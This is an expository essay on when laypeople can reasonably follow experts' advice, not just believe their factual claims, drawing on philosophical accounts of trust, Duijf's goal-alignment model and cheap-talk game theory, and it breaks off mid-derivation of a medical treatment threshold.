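# Whether experts share the public's goals, and how to check before trusting their advice

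## Believing an expert and following an expert's advice

People rely on experts for things they cannot work out alone, such as whether a lump is cancer or how fast an infection is spreading. They often also ask experts what to do. Philosophers have written a great deal about when a layperson may reasonably believe an expert, but much less about when they may reasonably follow an expert's advice. These questions differ because what a person has reason to do depends on what they want as well as on the facts.

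An adviser (a person, a committee or an AI system) makes a recommendation to a recipient, who may be a single patient or a whole public. Every recommendation has a goal, which includes what the adviser hopes to achieve, for whom, and what else may be sacrificed to achieve it. Advisers often leave the goal unstated, and some have never put it into words even for themselves.

### What a recommendation contains

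Any recommendation rests on claims about what will happen, a goal, and a step from these to an action. Fileva's *What Do Experts Know?* separates these parts in the case of the spring 2020 lockdowns, which were usually explained by saying that epidemiologists had recommended them. Epidemiologists know how a virus spreads, but a lockdown also damages the economy and isolates people who live alone, some of whom become seriously depressed. Epidemiologists are not experts on all of these effects. Even if someone had forecast every effect correctly, someone would still have had to weigh them against each other, and it is hard to see why training in epidemiology would help with that.

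A medical case shows the same thing on a smaller scale. *Judging Expert Trustworthiness* (Bennett, 2022) adapts it from Emanuel and Emanuel's *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship*. A 43-year-old woman has a ductal carcinoma in her breast, with no evidence that it has spread. Her doctor explains which treatments suit this cancer, and she accepts this without checking it with anyone else. The doctor then recommends surgery and radiation for the tumour, plus chemotherapy to stop the cancer from spreading. The chemotherapy will mean months of great discomfort, and she has recently divorced and gone back to work.

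The factual claims here are the diagnosis, the protective effect of chemotherapy and its side effects. The goal is roughly to minimise the risk of spread, giving little weight to a few bad months. The step is the judgement that chemotherapy serves this goal better than going without it. The patient can accept these facts and still hesitate, without thinking the doctor has made a medical mistake. She may suspect that the doctor underestimated how much returning to work matters to her, overestimated how much she would give up to lower the risk, or never considered her circumstances and simply minimised the danger to her health.

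Fileva describes a similar patient, Ana. Chemotherapy would cut the chance of Ana's cancer returning by 10 percent, but it would cause hair loss, anaemia and nausea, and take her away for several months from a career she is still building. The same treatment may well be worthwhile for Sam, who is seventy-five, retired and already bald. An adviser who recommends it to both is implicitly applying the same trade-off between recurrence and everything else, and Ana may not accept that trade-off. Fileva then supposes that every oncologist agrees Ana should have the treatment, because their training has made them focus so much on recurrence that they can no longer take competing values seriously. On her view, these oncologists may *know* the risks and benefits, but they do not even have an expert opinion on whether Ana should go ahead.

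She also describes a case where the gap between facts and advice doesn't matter. An injection would save Vincent's life, with no side effects and hardly any pain. The advice to take it still contains a value ranking (an injection is less bad than death), but no other ranking is reasonable, so Vincent gains nothing by asking whose ranking it is. The gap deserves attention when sensible people could rank the outcomes differently.

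### Two kinds of trust

Bennett names the two attitudes, one of which the breast cancer patient has without the other. *Epistemic trust* is believing something because the adviser says it is so. *Recommendation trust* is believing that one should do something because the adviser says one should. He distinguishes both from practical trust, which means staking something important on how another person will behave. Parents trust a babysitter practically when they leave their child with the babysitter, and epistemically when they believe the babysitter's report of the evening.

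A person can do as an adviser says without recommendation trust. In Bennett (2020), *Should I Do as I'm Told?*, a friend in the car advises the driver to avoid the M25, London's orbital motorway, because of the traffic. The driver has good reason to expect the detour to take just as long, but takes it anyway, perhaps to humour the friend or because the friend is intimidating. Similarly, people may obey health guidance because they fear the authorities, so high compliance is weak evidence that they trust the advice.

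To explain when recommendation trust is reasonable, Bennett starts from a principle that the philosopher John Hardwig proposed for belief. According to Hardwig, if I have good reasons to think that you have good reasons to believe a claim, then I have good reasons to believe it too, even if I could never examine the evidence. For example, suppose a doctor tells me that CPR has a 20 percent chance of saving someone whose heart stops outside hospital. If I have good reason to think the doctor is competent, well informed and sincere, I have good reason to believe the figure.

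Bennett shows that reasons for action do not transfer from an expert to me the way evidence does. I can have good reasons to think that you have good reasons for holding that I should do something, and still have no good reasons to do it. Suppose the same doctor suggests that I sign a form telling medical staff not to attempt CPR on me. The doctor has seen too many families go through a failed attempt, and expects that patients who do survive will live only a few more days, with broken ribs and severe pain. Suppose also that these are good reasons for the doctor to hold that view. If I am deeply convinced that medicine exists to preserve life at all costs, I may reject those reasons outright, rather than accept them as good but outweighed.

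Bennett admits in a note that the failure of the principle for advice may also refute Hardwig's principle for belief. "You should sign the form" looks like just another claim, so the principle for advice looks like a special case of Hardwig's, and if a special case is false, the general principle is false too. He leaves the matter open, but tentatively suggests limiting Hardwig's principle to non-moral facts.

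Under Bennett's revised condition, I reasonably trust a recommendation when I have good reason to think that the adviser has good reason to think that it fits my values. The condition includes the adviser's reasons because, if the advice only had to fit my values, I could work out for myself what to do, find that an adviser happened to say the same, and call that trust. Bennett calls this recognising a coincidence. To let an adviser do part of my deliberation, I need good reason to think the adviser understands what I care about, and I can have that before I know what the right action is. A doctor can give a patient such a reason by asking about her job and her plans for the year before recommending anything.

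An adviser can meet this condition without sharing the recipient's values. The breast cancer doctor might readily choose chemotherapy if the decision were personal. But if the doctor knows what the return to work means to this patient and advises her on that basis, she has reason to follow the advice. Common values are only a useful short cut, since a like-minded adviser is more likely to guess right. The condition depends on goal alignment, the degree to which the goal an adviser *acts on* is one the recipient holds (some authors call it interest alignment). Bennett does not specify how close the alignment must be, a question the philosopher Hein Duijf has modelled formally.

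The condition does not license selfishness. Bennett's example of someone who reasonably refuses advice is a person who breaks a stay-at-home rule to keep caring for a loved one. In his earlier article, Bennett writes of the recipient's "interest" and deliberately keeps the word loose, so that it covers advice both to someone who wants to lift heavier weights and to a smoker who has no present wish to stop. He wants to allow for advisers who teach us to change our ends. But this also lets a doctor who thinks survival is in every patient's interest, whatever the patient says, claim to meet the condition. The later wording, in terms of values, makes that claim harder to defend, though it is less useful in the smoker's case.

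Someone might object that the patient simply thinks her doctor's expertise ends with the facts, so no second kind of trust is involved. Bennett replies that some patients do want guidance from a doctor as a doctor, because of the doctor's technical skill and experience with people in a similar position. Fileva draws nearly the opposite lesson, that laypeople should press experts to stick to describing the facts and do the weighing themselves. Fileva's advice is sound for Ana, who has time to think. It works less well in an emergency, or for someone who is ill and frightened and wants to be told what to do. In those cases, we still need to ask what would make such guidance trustworthy.

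### Three ways to accept the facts and doubt the advice

People can believe what experts say about the facts and still not follow their advice. Bennett describes three people who accept everything public health scientists say about the disease in a pandemic but decline to defer to them on policy. Others who balk at expert advice may just be careful about the facts, since a wrong belief can kill in a pandemic.

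Person A thinks the wrong values are driving the advice. A suspects that personal liberty counted for too little when the experts deliberated.

Person B shares the experts' goal, a functioning health service, but doubts their strategy. The experts want to keep hospital admissions down and will risk severe economic damage to do it. B thinks it would be better for the health service to protect the economy, and with it future health care funding.

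Person C belongs to an ethnic minority and suspects that the advice suits other people. A policy that depends on working from home favours people with middle-income office jobs, which are easy to do at home, and puts extra burdens on workers in low-paid services. C need not think anyone intended this unequal effect.

A, B and C doubt different parts of the recommendation, so different evidence would answer them. A disputes the goal, which epidemiology cannot settle. C disputes whom the goal is for, and figures on how the policy affects different groups would bear directly on that. B's case is the least clear. Whether a recession would leave hospitals short of money is partly a factual question for economists, so B may simply not believe the experts on a subject outside their field. Bennett can still say that B believes them on everything within it. But anyone who meets someone like B would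 do well to ask for an economic forecast before concluding that the disagreement is about more than the facts. B's case also shows that a shared goal does not guarantee good advice.

### Which signs of a good expert carry over to advice

A layperson usually cannot check an expert's reasoning and has to look for outward signs instead. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (Anderson, 2011) gives the best-known list of these signs, which has four headings and is designed for anyone with a high-school education and access to the Web.

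Under *expertise*, she ranks people from lowest to highest: laypeople, holders of science degrees, scientists with doctorates in other fields, those trained in the field in question, those who publish in it, and its recognised leaders. The weight of a person's word rises most steeply over the top ranks. Under *honesty*, she lists things that should lower confidence: conflicts of interest (such as money from someone with a stake in the claim), past fraud, cherry-picked data, and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. *Epistemic responsibility* means answering to other inquirers, and one way to fail at it is what she calls dialogic irrationality. For example, a denier of evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a line of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, with the hind limbs shrinking and the nostrils moving up the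 head. The denier then repeats the claim. Even a listener who knows nothing about whales can see that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist. The last heading is *consensus* among experts who pass the other tests, which a layperson can look for in surveys of the literature, surveys of experts, and reports from bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences.

Anderson tried the list on human-caused climate change, using only the top results of a simple Google search, and found a clear answer. In one survey of the research literature she found this way, 75 percent of papers endorsed the theory or took it for granted, 25 percent took no position, and none rejected it. Critics doubt that ordinary people can apply every criterion so easily. Melissa Lane points out that credentials help people identify cranks but help much less when well-qualified scientists from different fields disagree.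 Bennett illustrates her point with the question of whether children should attend primary school during a pandemic. That is already a question about what to do, so some of the disagreement may not have been about science.

Bennett accepts the list, for the sake of argument, as a workable guide to whom to believe, and then asks which of its criteria still apply when the expert is giving advice. Honesty still applies, because if I have good reason to think that advisers do not believe their own recommendation, or are misleading the public about masks, I have good reason not to follow them. Responsiveness applies too. Suppose a journalist asks why the advice is to wear masks in all public spaces when the evidence shows a large difference in risk between indoors and outdoors. An adviser who denies that the evidence exists, or repeats the previous answer, gives the audience a reason to hold back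 from following the advice, as does a government that never allows questions. Bennett would rename this criterion dialogic responsibility, because it now covers more than knowledge.

Credentials do not show that an adviser understands the recipient. A professor may know the epidemiology thoroughly but know very little about the balance of risk that people near the end of life prefer, or about how religious commitments bear on a decision during an epidemic. Anderson's ladder does not measure that kind of knowledge, and she did not intend it to. She says that scientists have no special expertise in the value judgements that enter their work. Credentials are still necessary, because advice based on factual errors is bad whatever its goal. Bennett goes further and argues that credentials can count against an adviser. Where a wide social gap separates people with academic qualifications from everyone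 else, a recipient may reasonably take the qualifications as a sign that the adviser lives among people with different priorities.

Consensus has the same weakness, perhaps to a greater degree. If I have reason to think that experts do not understand what matters to people like me, learning that they all agree will not reassure me. I may think they agree because they lead similar lives. Bennett cites American and British polls in which black and minority ethnic respondents were much more reluctant to accept a COVID-19 vaccine, which some people attribute to alienation from health institutions. This is weak evidence for his point, because the reluctance could come from doubts about the facts as easily as from doubts about the goal.

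Anderson's own account of why consensus has value provides a better argument for his conclusion. Consensus impresses her because it means that inquirers who differ in field, access to evidence, method and cognitive style have converged. She doesn't list differences in values or social position, so a group can be as varied as she asks and still want the same thing. Psychiatrists once broadly agreed in classing homosexuality as a disorder, which Fileva gives as a case of expert agreement that included a value judgement. She also cites a study by Victor Fuchs in which economists broadly agreed on factual questions but split almost evenly on value-laden ones. A recipient who hears that "the experts agree" should find out whether the question they agreed on was factual or value-laden.

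### Values inside the factual claims

Many philosophers of science think values affect experts' factual claims as well as their advice. Their reason is inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a claim. Evidence almost never settles a claim completely, so a scientist has to decide when there is enough of it, and that decision depends on how bad each mistake would be.

In *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, Douglas gives the example of toxicologists choosing a curve to fit data on the harm a chemical does. One curve has a threshold, a dose below which the chemical does no harm. The other is a straight line through zero, which implies that every dose does some harm. Both have a biological rationale: the body can defend itself against small doses, but in a large population someone's defences will be weakened on any given day. Neither curve is clearly simpler. The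 straight line generally gives more protection to public health, while the threshold gives more protection against needless regulation. When data and theory don't settle the choice, it depends on which error one would rather risk. As a rough illustration, if wrongly calling a chemical safe is nine times as bad as wrongly calling it harmful, one should call it safe only when the probability that it is safe exceeds 90 percent. If the two errors are equally bad, the probability only has to exceed 50 percent.

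Douglas argues that experts may use values to decide how much evidence is enough, which she calls an indirect role for values. They may not use values in place of evidence, which would be a direct role, and an expert who does so is biased. As a practical sign of the difference, she says that experts who use values properly change their views when new evidence comes in, while biased experts often cannot say what evidence would change their conclusion.

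If a forecast of infections reflects a judgement about whether overestimates or underestimates are worse, then believing it also seems to require some agreement on values, which is a problem for the distinction between the two kinds of trust. Bennett concedes that even well-placed epistemic trust sometimes requires such agreement. (One proposal, called democratic values, is that scientists should use the values of the public or its representatives.) But he replies that the values behind the testimony and the values behind the recommendation can differ. Persons B and C may agree that modellers should lean towards pessimism, because missing a wave of infection would be worse than a false alarm. They then share the values needed to believe the forecast, even though B still thinks the experts favour the wrong measures and C still thinks the measures favour other people.

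The reply refutes the claim that the two kinds of trust are the same, but it leaves the boundary between them rather blurred, because a recipient given a single number cannot easily tell how much caution went into it. Bennett uses the distinction between direct and indirect roles for values to identify one clear difference. Values in the direct role are a fault in a factual claim but necessary in a recommendation, because the facts alone do not imply "have the chemotherapy" unless someone also judges that avoiding a recurrence is worth the harms of treatment. Recipients therefore cannot use the rule that protects facts from wishful thinking to judge whether the goal behind the advice is a good one.

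### Whether trust needs shared values at all

Some philosophers think the emphasis on values has gone too far. Metzen (2024), in *Objectivity, shared values, and trust* (*Synthese*), argues that trust in science can rest either on shared values or on objectivity, by which she mainly means the social practices through which scientists produce and criticise claims.

Metzen's opponents accept that we can rely on sound procedures but deny that this amounts to trust. They borrow Annette Baier's distinction between trust and mere reliance. Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk, but they would have had no reason to feel betrayed if he had slept in. Similarly, a car that breaks down disappoints its owner but doesn't betray them. If scientific procedure is like the car, we merely rely on it. Metzen answers with Katherine Hawley's account of trust, on which trusting people to do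 something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to keep it. Scientists take on commitments as part of their job, including to assess the evidence properly and to follow the standards of their field. Unlike a car, they can therefore betray people by breaking their commitments.

Metzen discusses the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, which Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, since retracted, linked to autism. Gürol Irzik and Faik Kurtulmus attribute parents' distrust to a difference in values, since the scientists care first about public health and the parents about their own child. Stephen John describes a parent who believes that proper science gives every dissenter a hearing and learns that the profession cast Wakefield out. This parent is wrong about how science works, but the distrust has nothing to do with values. Metzen thinks both analyses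 are right, but about different kinds of trust. "Thick" trust is trust in someone's goodwill towards the things I care about, and its failure resembles a personal betrayal. "Thin" trust is trust that someone will keep their commitments, and scientists can earn it from people whose values they do not share or do not know. Almassi, in *Relationally Responsive Expert Trustworthiness*, gives goodwill a larger role, arguing that it and responsiveness matter even to trust in experts, which others tend to reduce to reliability.

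Metzen restricts her argument for thin trust to trust in what scientists say. In a closing remark, she suggests that thin trust may also matter if we want the public to act on scientists' recommendations, especially where the audience's values are unknown or very mixed. She does not argue for this, and her own treatment of the vaccine case points to a difficulty. Germany's public health institute declares a commitment to protect and improve the health of the population. If its scientists keep that commitment perfectly, a parent who puts their own child first has no grounds to accuse them of breaking it, and on Hawley's account should neither trust nor distrust them here. That parent may well believe the scientists' figures on the vaccine's safety. But the kept commitment gives the parent a reason to follow their advice only if the parent also has reason to think that what is good for the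 population is good for the child.

A commitment can close that gap if it has the right content. Suppose a doctor commits to advising each patient by that patient's own priorities, and a patient has good reason to think the doctor finds out what hers are and keeps the commitment. She then meets Bennett's condition, and she and the doctor only need to agree about whose priorities the advice should serve.

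## How much agreement on goals is enough

Bennett's condition for recommendation trust doesn't specify how closely the adviser's goal must match the recipient's. Requiring a perfect match would be too strict, because a patient would have to refuse advice from nearly every doctor she meets. In *Should one trust experts?*, Duijf (2021) uses probabilities to argue that the agreement a recipient needs depends on how much more the adviser knows than the recipient.

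### Duijf's model

A layperson has to choose between two options, one of which serves her interests better. Her interests include anything that motivates her, such as altruism or fairness. On her own, she picks the better option with probability L, which is at least 0.5 because she could toss a coin. The expert picks the option that better serves the expert's own interests with probability E, which is higher than L. Goal alignment, α, is the probability that the same option is best for both of them.

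A low α doesn't imply ill will. In one of Duijf's examples, a political expert tells someone which party to vote for without knowing what that voter cares about. The expert may wish the voter well and still recommend the wrong party.

The advice can serve the layperson in two ways. Their interests may coincide and the expert may judge correctly, which has probability αE. Or their interests may be opposed and the expert may make a mistake, which has probability (1 − α)(1 − E). With only two options, a mistake by an opposed expert lands on the option that is best for the layperson. The chance that the advice serves her is therefore

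αE + (1 − α)(1 − E).

She should defer when this is at least L, her chance of getting it right alone. Solving for α gives

α ≥ (L + E − 1) / (2E − 1).

If L is 0.6 and E is 0.8, α must be at least 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. With the same L, if E is 0.9, α must be at least 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.

| Expert's competence (E) | Lowest α at which a layperson with L = 0.6 should defer |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.00 |
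| 0.7 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.625 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 |

Doubling any of these probabilities and subtracting one gives its edge over chance, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for certainty. The edge of the advice equals the edge of α multiplied by the edge of E, which explains the pattern in the numbers. With E at 0.8 and α at 0.67, the edges are 0.6 and about 0.33. Their product is about 0.2, the same edge as a layperson who is right 60 percent of the time.

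When α is above one half, the advice can't be right more often than either α or E, because multiplying an edge by a number below one shrinks it. The layperson therefore should not defer if α is below L, however accurate the expert is. When α is below one half, its edge is negative, so a larger E makes the product more negative. At α = 0.4, advice from an expert with E = 0.6 serves the layperson 48 percent of the time, and advice from one with E = 0.9 only 42 percent of the time. The better expert's advice serves her less often because that expert is more likely to identify the option that would suit her and advise against it.

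Duijf applies the rule to two simplified cases. If a general practitioner's interests align with a patient's 80 percent of the time and the practitioner's competence is 90 percent, the patient should defer unless she can pick the right treatment herself at least 74 percent of the time. If a citizen is 70 percent confident that a policy expert's interests match hers, and her own competence is 60 percent, she should defer once the expert's competence exceeds 75 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show that a wide gap in knowledge can make up for a fair amount of disagreement about goals.

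### What a record of good advice can show

Duijf shows that an adviser's track record cannot separate competence from shared goals, so a recipient cannot rely on it to avoid asking about goals. A doctor who wants exactly what the patient wants but is not very good (E = 0.6, α = 1) gives her the right advice 60 percent of the time. So does a doctor who never makes a medical mistake but whose goals match hers only 60 percent of the time (E = 1, α = 0.6).

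More data won't help the patient tell the two doctors apart, because the record depends only on the product of the edges of E and α, and infinitely many pairs give the same product. If her own competence is 0.6, she will disagree with either doctor 48 percent of the time, and in 24 percent of all cases she will be right and the doctor wrong. It still matters which doctor she has, because she could get a second opinion on the medicine if she has the first, but would do better to explain what she wants from treatment if she has the second.

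She might find out E separately, for instance by checking the doctor's predictions on questions where goals hardly matter. She could then use the doctor's record to estimate α, but this would take a long time. Duijf supposes that E is known to be 0.8 and that the expert was right in seven cases out of ten. The chance of that score is 18 percent if α is 0.6 and 26 percent if α is 0.8, so the score is only weak evidence for the higher value. To tell these two values apart by the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference), she would need about a hundred pieces of advice, which is more than most patients get from one doctor.

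She would also have to learn afterwards which option had been better, but someone who has had chemotherapy rarely finds out what would have happened without it. She can then judge only by how often she and the doctor disagree, which is even weaker evidence. With L at 0.6 and E at 0.8, the rate of disagreement falls only from 56 to 44 percent as α rises from 0 to 1. Duijf concludes that it is hard to see how frequent disagreement alone could justify distrust.

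A long record of being right 90 percent of the time shows that E and α are both at least 0.9, because advice that beats a coin toss cannot be right more often than either. Duijf makes the related point that there are limits to how far one can reasonably doubt an expert's competence and sincerity at once. The two explanations are hard to separate mainly when the record is mediocre. But even an excellent record is an average over past decisions, and it may be a poor guide to the next one if that is the first on which the adviser and the recipient want different things.

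### Testing the assumptions

The requirement that α exceed one half comes from having only two options. Suppose there are ten treatments, and that an expert who makes a mistake is equally likely to pick any of the other nine. An expert with E = 0.8 and α = 0.3 then recommends the layperson's best treatment about 26 percent of the time. A layperson who would choose it only 20 percent of the time alone does better to follow the advice. With ten options, greater competence makes the advice worse only when α is below 0.1.

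The model also scores each person by how often they are right, regardless of how bad their mistakes are. This favours experts who are usually right but occasionally recommend something the recipient would find disastrous. If she can guess which decisions those mistakes would affect, she may reasonably make those herself and defer on the rest.

The model also simplifies by treating goals as either shared or opposed. Ana and her oncologist both want her to live and to be comfortable, and differ only in how much weight they give each. We can still use the model if we read α as the share of decisions on which their weights would lead to the same choice. For Vincent's painless life-saving injection, α is close to 1 with almost any doctor. For Ana's chemotherapy, it may be much lower, because a modest difference in weights could change the choice. A recipient should therefore estimate α for the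 decision she faces, since an average over all her decisions with an adviser will include many on which nearly anyone would have agreed.

Duijf assumes that the layperson and the expert judge independently, which is doubtful if the layperson has been reading the same newspapers as the expert or has already absorbed some of the expert's views. The main result, the rule for deferring, still holds because when the two disagree, which of them is right more often depends only on each person's overall rate of success. Shared sources do change how often they disagree, and so change the 48 percent and 24 percent above.

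The last assumption is that the layperson knows her own interests. Duijf notes that people are often less sure, and that this strengthens the case for deferring, since someone unsure of what she wants is less likely to choose well alone. That seems right, but it also makes α harder to estimate. A smoker who can't say whether he wants to quit will have trouble judging whether his doctor shares his goal.

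### Advisers who anticipate the reaction

Duijf assumes that experts do not react to what the layperson does with their advice. Suppose a layperson knew that her expert's interests were always opposed to hers, and that the expert's competence was 90 percent. She could do the opposite of whatever the expert recommended and be right 90 percent of the time. But an expert who noticed this would reverse the recommendations, and her strategy would stop working.

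Economists study such situations with game theory, looking for an *equilibrium*, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behavior. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji, 1992) gives a small example. Only the adviser sees which of two equally likely situations has arisen, and the recipient chooses one of two actions. In each situation, the adviser prefers the action that is worse for the recipient. The adviser would therefore lie if the recipient believed the reports, and tell the truth if the recipient assumed they were false. In equilibrium, the message conveys nothing, and the recipient takes the action that looked best before hearing it.

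Most advisers share some of the recipient's goals but not all of them. The standard model of such cases comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). An adviser knows a fact that the recipient lacks and sends a message about it, and the recipient then chooses an action that affects both. Economists call the message *cheap talk* because it costs nothing to send and, in the basic model, the recipient cannot check it. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) suggests a typical application in which the recipient decides how much to spend on a public project and the adviser always favours spending somewhat more.

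Suppose a council will spend between nothing and £1 million on flood defences. The amount that best serves the council's goals, *m*, depends on how bad the floods will be. Only its engineer knows this, and the council considers every value of *m* in that range equally likely. If the council spends *y*, with both amounts in millions of pounds, its loss is (*y* − *m*)², so large errors are much worse than small ones. The engineer's loss is (*y* − *m* − *b*)², where *b* is the engineer's bias, which the council knows. If *b* is 0.05, the engineer always wants the council to spend £50,000 more than *m*.

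The engineer can't credibly report the exact amount needed. If the council believed the report, the engineer would add £50,000. If the council subtracted £50,000 from every figure, the engineer would add £100,000, and so on. But the engineer would also dislike seeing £900,000 spent on a minor problem. Because their disagreement is limited, some honest communication is possible. In equilibrium, the engineer in effect reports only which interval the right amount falls in, such as "a little" or "a lot".

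When the engineer reports an interval, the council spends the amount at its midpoint. At a cut-off between two intervals, the engineer must be indifferent between reporting one and reporting the other. If the engineer preferred one, they would also prefer it for amounts just across the cut-off, where they are supposed to report the other. The engineer's ideal amount at the cut-off, which is the cut-off plus b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. This requires each interval to be 4b longer than the one below it.

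When b is 0.05, each interval is 0.2 longer than the last. Three intervals of length x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4 must add up to 1, so x is about 0.13. The cut-offs fall at about 0.13 and 0.47, as Dickhaut and colleagues also found by computer. The council spends roughly £67,000, £300,000 or £733,000, depending on the message. A fourth interval won't fit, because the extra lengths alone would come to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than 1. The engineer can send at most three distinguishable messages.

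Dean (2017) shows in *Cheap Talk* that N messages are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. Two messages therefore require b to be below 0.25. At 0.25 the lower interval shrinks to nothing, and at that value or above the engineer conveys no information, even though both sides still want more spending when the floods will be worse.

The intervals are shortest at the low end, so the council learns most when the engineer recommends spending little. Advice against spending is fairly precise when it comes from someone known to like spending. Advice to spend a lot could mean any amount from £467,000 to £1 million.

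Shared goals don't guarantee communication either. Sobel points out that any cheap-talk game with an equilibrium has one in which the recipient ignores the message, so the adviser has no reason to make it informative. This is true even if their interests are identical. But Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further conditions, both sides expect to do better in equilibria with more messages. If they settle on the most informative one, the recipient does better as their preferences become more similar. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that these equilibria exist and gave a correct one.

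### When a recipient can get more from a biased adviser

A biased adviser can convey much more when the recipient can check the evidence. Sobel considers an adviser who always wants a higher action and who can withhold evidence but not lie. An adviser with the strongest possible case will prove it. The recipient then knows that anyone who stays silent has a weaker case, so the adviser with the next strongest case gains by proving it, and so on until everyone has revealed what they know. A biased engineer with flood records that the council can verify may tell it as much as an unbiased one.

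Sobel also describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh on advisers who compare several things at once. An engineer who wants more money for every project cannot be believed about how much each one needs, but may still be believed about which of two needs more. A second adviser with a different bias can also help.

These remedies have limits when the adviser can withhold evidence. *Competence and Advice* (Denisenko, Hafer and Landa, 2024) models a political leader who wants policy to follow the facts and an adviser who wants it to stay closer to the status quo. The adviser cannot fake evidence and gets a reward for handing it over. The leader reacts more strongly to evidence from an adviser known to be competent. If the adviser wants policy to move less than half as far as the leader would move it, the adviser would rather it not move at all, and the reward may not be enough to make revealing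 the evidence worthwhile. A less competent adviser has less reason to stay quiet because the leader will react less strongly. The leader may therefore do better with a less competent adviser who shares more evidence.

Denisenko and colleagues give the example of an ambassador who knows a great deal about corruption in the host country but suspects that the government at home wants the information to use against a political rival. The ambassador risks reassignment rather than share it. Requiring such advisers to disclose everything does not reliably solve the problem. The researchers find that when advisers can choose whether to gather evidence, a disclosure rule discourages the more competent ones from gathering it.

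Duijf's result about competence resembles this one but has a different cause. Duijf's competent opponent gives the layperson bad advice, which she can avoid by not deferring. The ambassador's competence leads to silence, which the leader can't overcome just by being more sceptical.

### Deferring, listening and taking only the facts

The two models differ on how partial agreement makes advice worse. In Duijf's model, the advice stays specific but is wrong for the recipient more often. In the 1982 model, the advice gets vaguer, but the recipient allows for the bias correctly and is not misled on average. The council also knows exactly which way its engineer leans and by how much, whereas Duijf's layperson knows only the probability that her expert shares her goals.

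In the flood example, the council usually does better to let the biased engineer decide than to listen to the engineer's advice and decide for itself. The engineer would spend exactly £50,000 too much every time. If the council listens and then decides, it makes no systematic error, but its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about £126,000, because it has so little detail to go on. The same calculation gives the following results for other biases.

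| Engineer's bias | Distinguishable messages | Typical error if the council listens and decides | Error if the engineer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 7 | £57,000 | £10,000 |
| £50,000 | 3 | £126,000 | £50,000 |
| £100,000 | 2 | £176,000 | £100,000 |
| £200,000 | 2 | £247,000 | £200,000 |
| £250,000 | 1 (nothing conveyed) | £289,000 | £250,000 |
| £300,000 | 1 (nothing conveyed) | £289,000 | £300,000 |

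Until the bias reaches about £289,000, the council does better to hand the decision to the engineer than to keep it. That threshold is beyond the point where the engineer's advice becomes worthless. Dessein (2002) shows more generally, in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, that delegating to a better-informed agent is better than consulting one, so long as the conflict is not too large relative to one's own uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes things worse, unless the conflict is extreme. An engineer who expects the council to second-guess them has a reason to slant the report, but will use everything they know if the decision is theirs.

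This supports Duijf's conclusion that deferring can be reasonable without full agreement, but it also shows that the recipient must meet two demanding conditions. First, she must actually give up the decision. A council that asked for an exact figure and promised to follow it would be tempted to subtract £50,000 after receiving it, and an engineer who expected that would inflate the figure. Second, she must know roughly how large the bias is. A council that guesses £50,000 when the truth is £500,000 would have done better to ignore the engineer.

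Work in formal epistemology can seem to show that agreement on goals is unnecessary and that accuracy is enough. It starts from the question of whose probabilities a person should use. Under an older principle, Reflection, a person who learns an expert's probability for a claim should adopt it. This fails when experts are unsure of their own expertise. If Bob is only 80 percent sure that he is the expert, then anyone who assumes he is the expert and adopts his probabilities ends up only 80 percent sure of what she has just assumed.

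A weaker principle called Total Trust avoids the problem. Under this principle, if one learns that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least a certain number, one's own estimate should be at least that high. Philosophers have proved that, when there are finitely many possibilities, trusting an expert in this way is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. It is also equivalent to preferring to base any decision on the expert's probabilities instead of one's own.

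This result assumes shared preferences. It describes decisions that combine the expert's probabilities with the *recipient's* view of how good or bad each outcome would be, so it gives no reason to defer to an expert who decides by a different view. In Duijf's terms, it covers only α = 1, where the rule for deferring reduces to requiring that E be at least L. An oncologist with perfectly accurate probabilities could satisfy the theorem and still choose wrongly for Ana by valuing the outcomes differently than she does.

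The theorem seems to support Fileva's suggestion that laypeople should take the facts from experts and weigh them themselves. Ana could ask for the probability of recurrence with and without chemotherapy and apply her own priorities. But this works only if she gets the oncologist's real probabilities, and in the 1982 model she would not. When the council asks its engineer a factual question, the engineer's preference about spending makes the answer less precise. That model assumes an adviser with no scruples about misleading people. Many doctors do have scruples, and would report the figures honestly even to a patient they expected to refuse treatment. A patient who can neither check the figures nor count on that honesty still has to consider what her doctor wants her to decide.

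## Finding the goal behind a recommendation

To judge how well an adviser's goal fits her own, a recipient first has to know what that goal is. Advisers often don't say, but she can usually work out a good deal of it from the advice and from how the adviser arrived at it. She can take four steps, in this order:

1. Read the adviser's remit. Who asked for the advice, what exactly did they ask, and what did they tell the adviser to ignore?
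2. List the outcomes that the adviser counted, and the people for whom the adviser counted them.
3. Recover the implied trade-off, which is the rate of exchange between two outcomes that the recommendation presupposes.
4. Ask what change in the facts, or in the aims, would reverse the advice.

The remit comes first because it can explain why an adviser left something out. A committee that ignores schooling may think it unimportant, or may have no authority to consider it. The list of outcomes comes before the trade-off because the reader needs to know what the adviser was trading. Advisers often mention considerations that did not affect their conclusion, so the last step shows which items on the list did.

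Finding the goal behind a single doctor's advice may take only a few minutes. Ana could ask her oncologist whether the advice is based on anything besides recurrence, and how small the benefit of chemotherapy would have to be for the oncologist to advise against it.

### Recovering a trade-off from a threshold

Medicine has a simple rule for the third step. Suppose a patient has a disease with probability *p*, and the doctor must decide whether to treat her without finding out for certain. If she has the disease, treatment does her an amount of good *B*, after subtracting its side effects. If she doesn't have it, treatment does her an amount of harm *H*. On average, treating such patients does *pB* of good and (1 − *p*)*H* of harm, so the doctor should treat when *pB* is larger. At the threshold, the two are equal:

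*pB* = (1 − *p*)*H*

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)*B* gives

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *H*/*B*.

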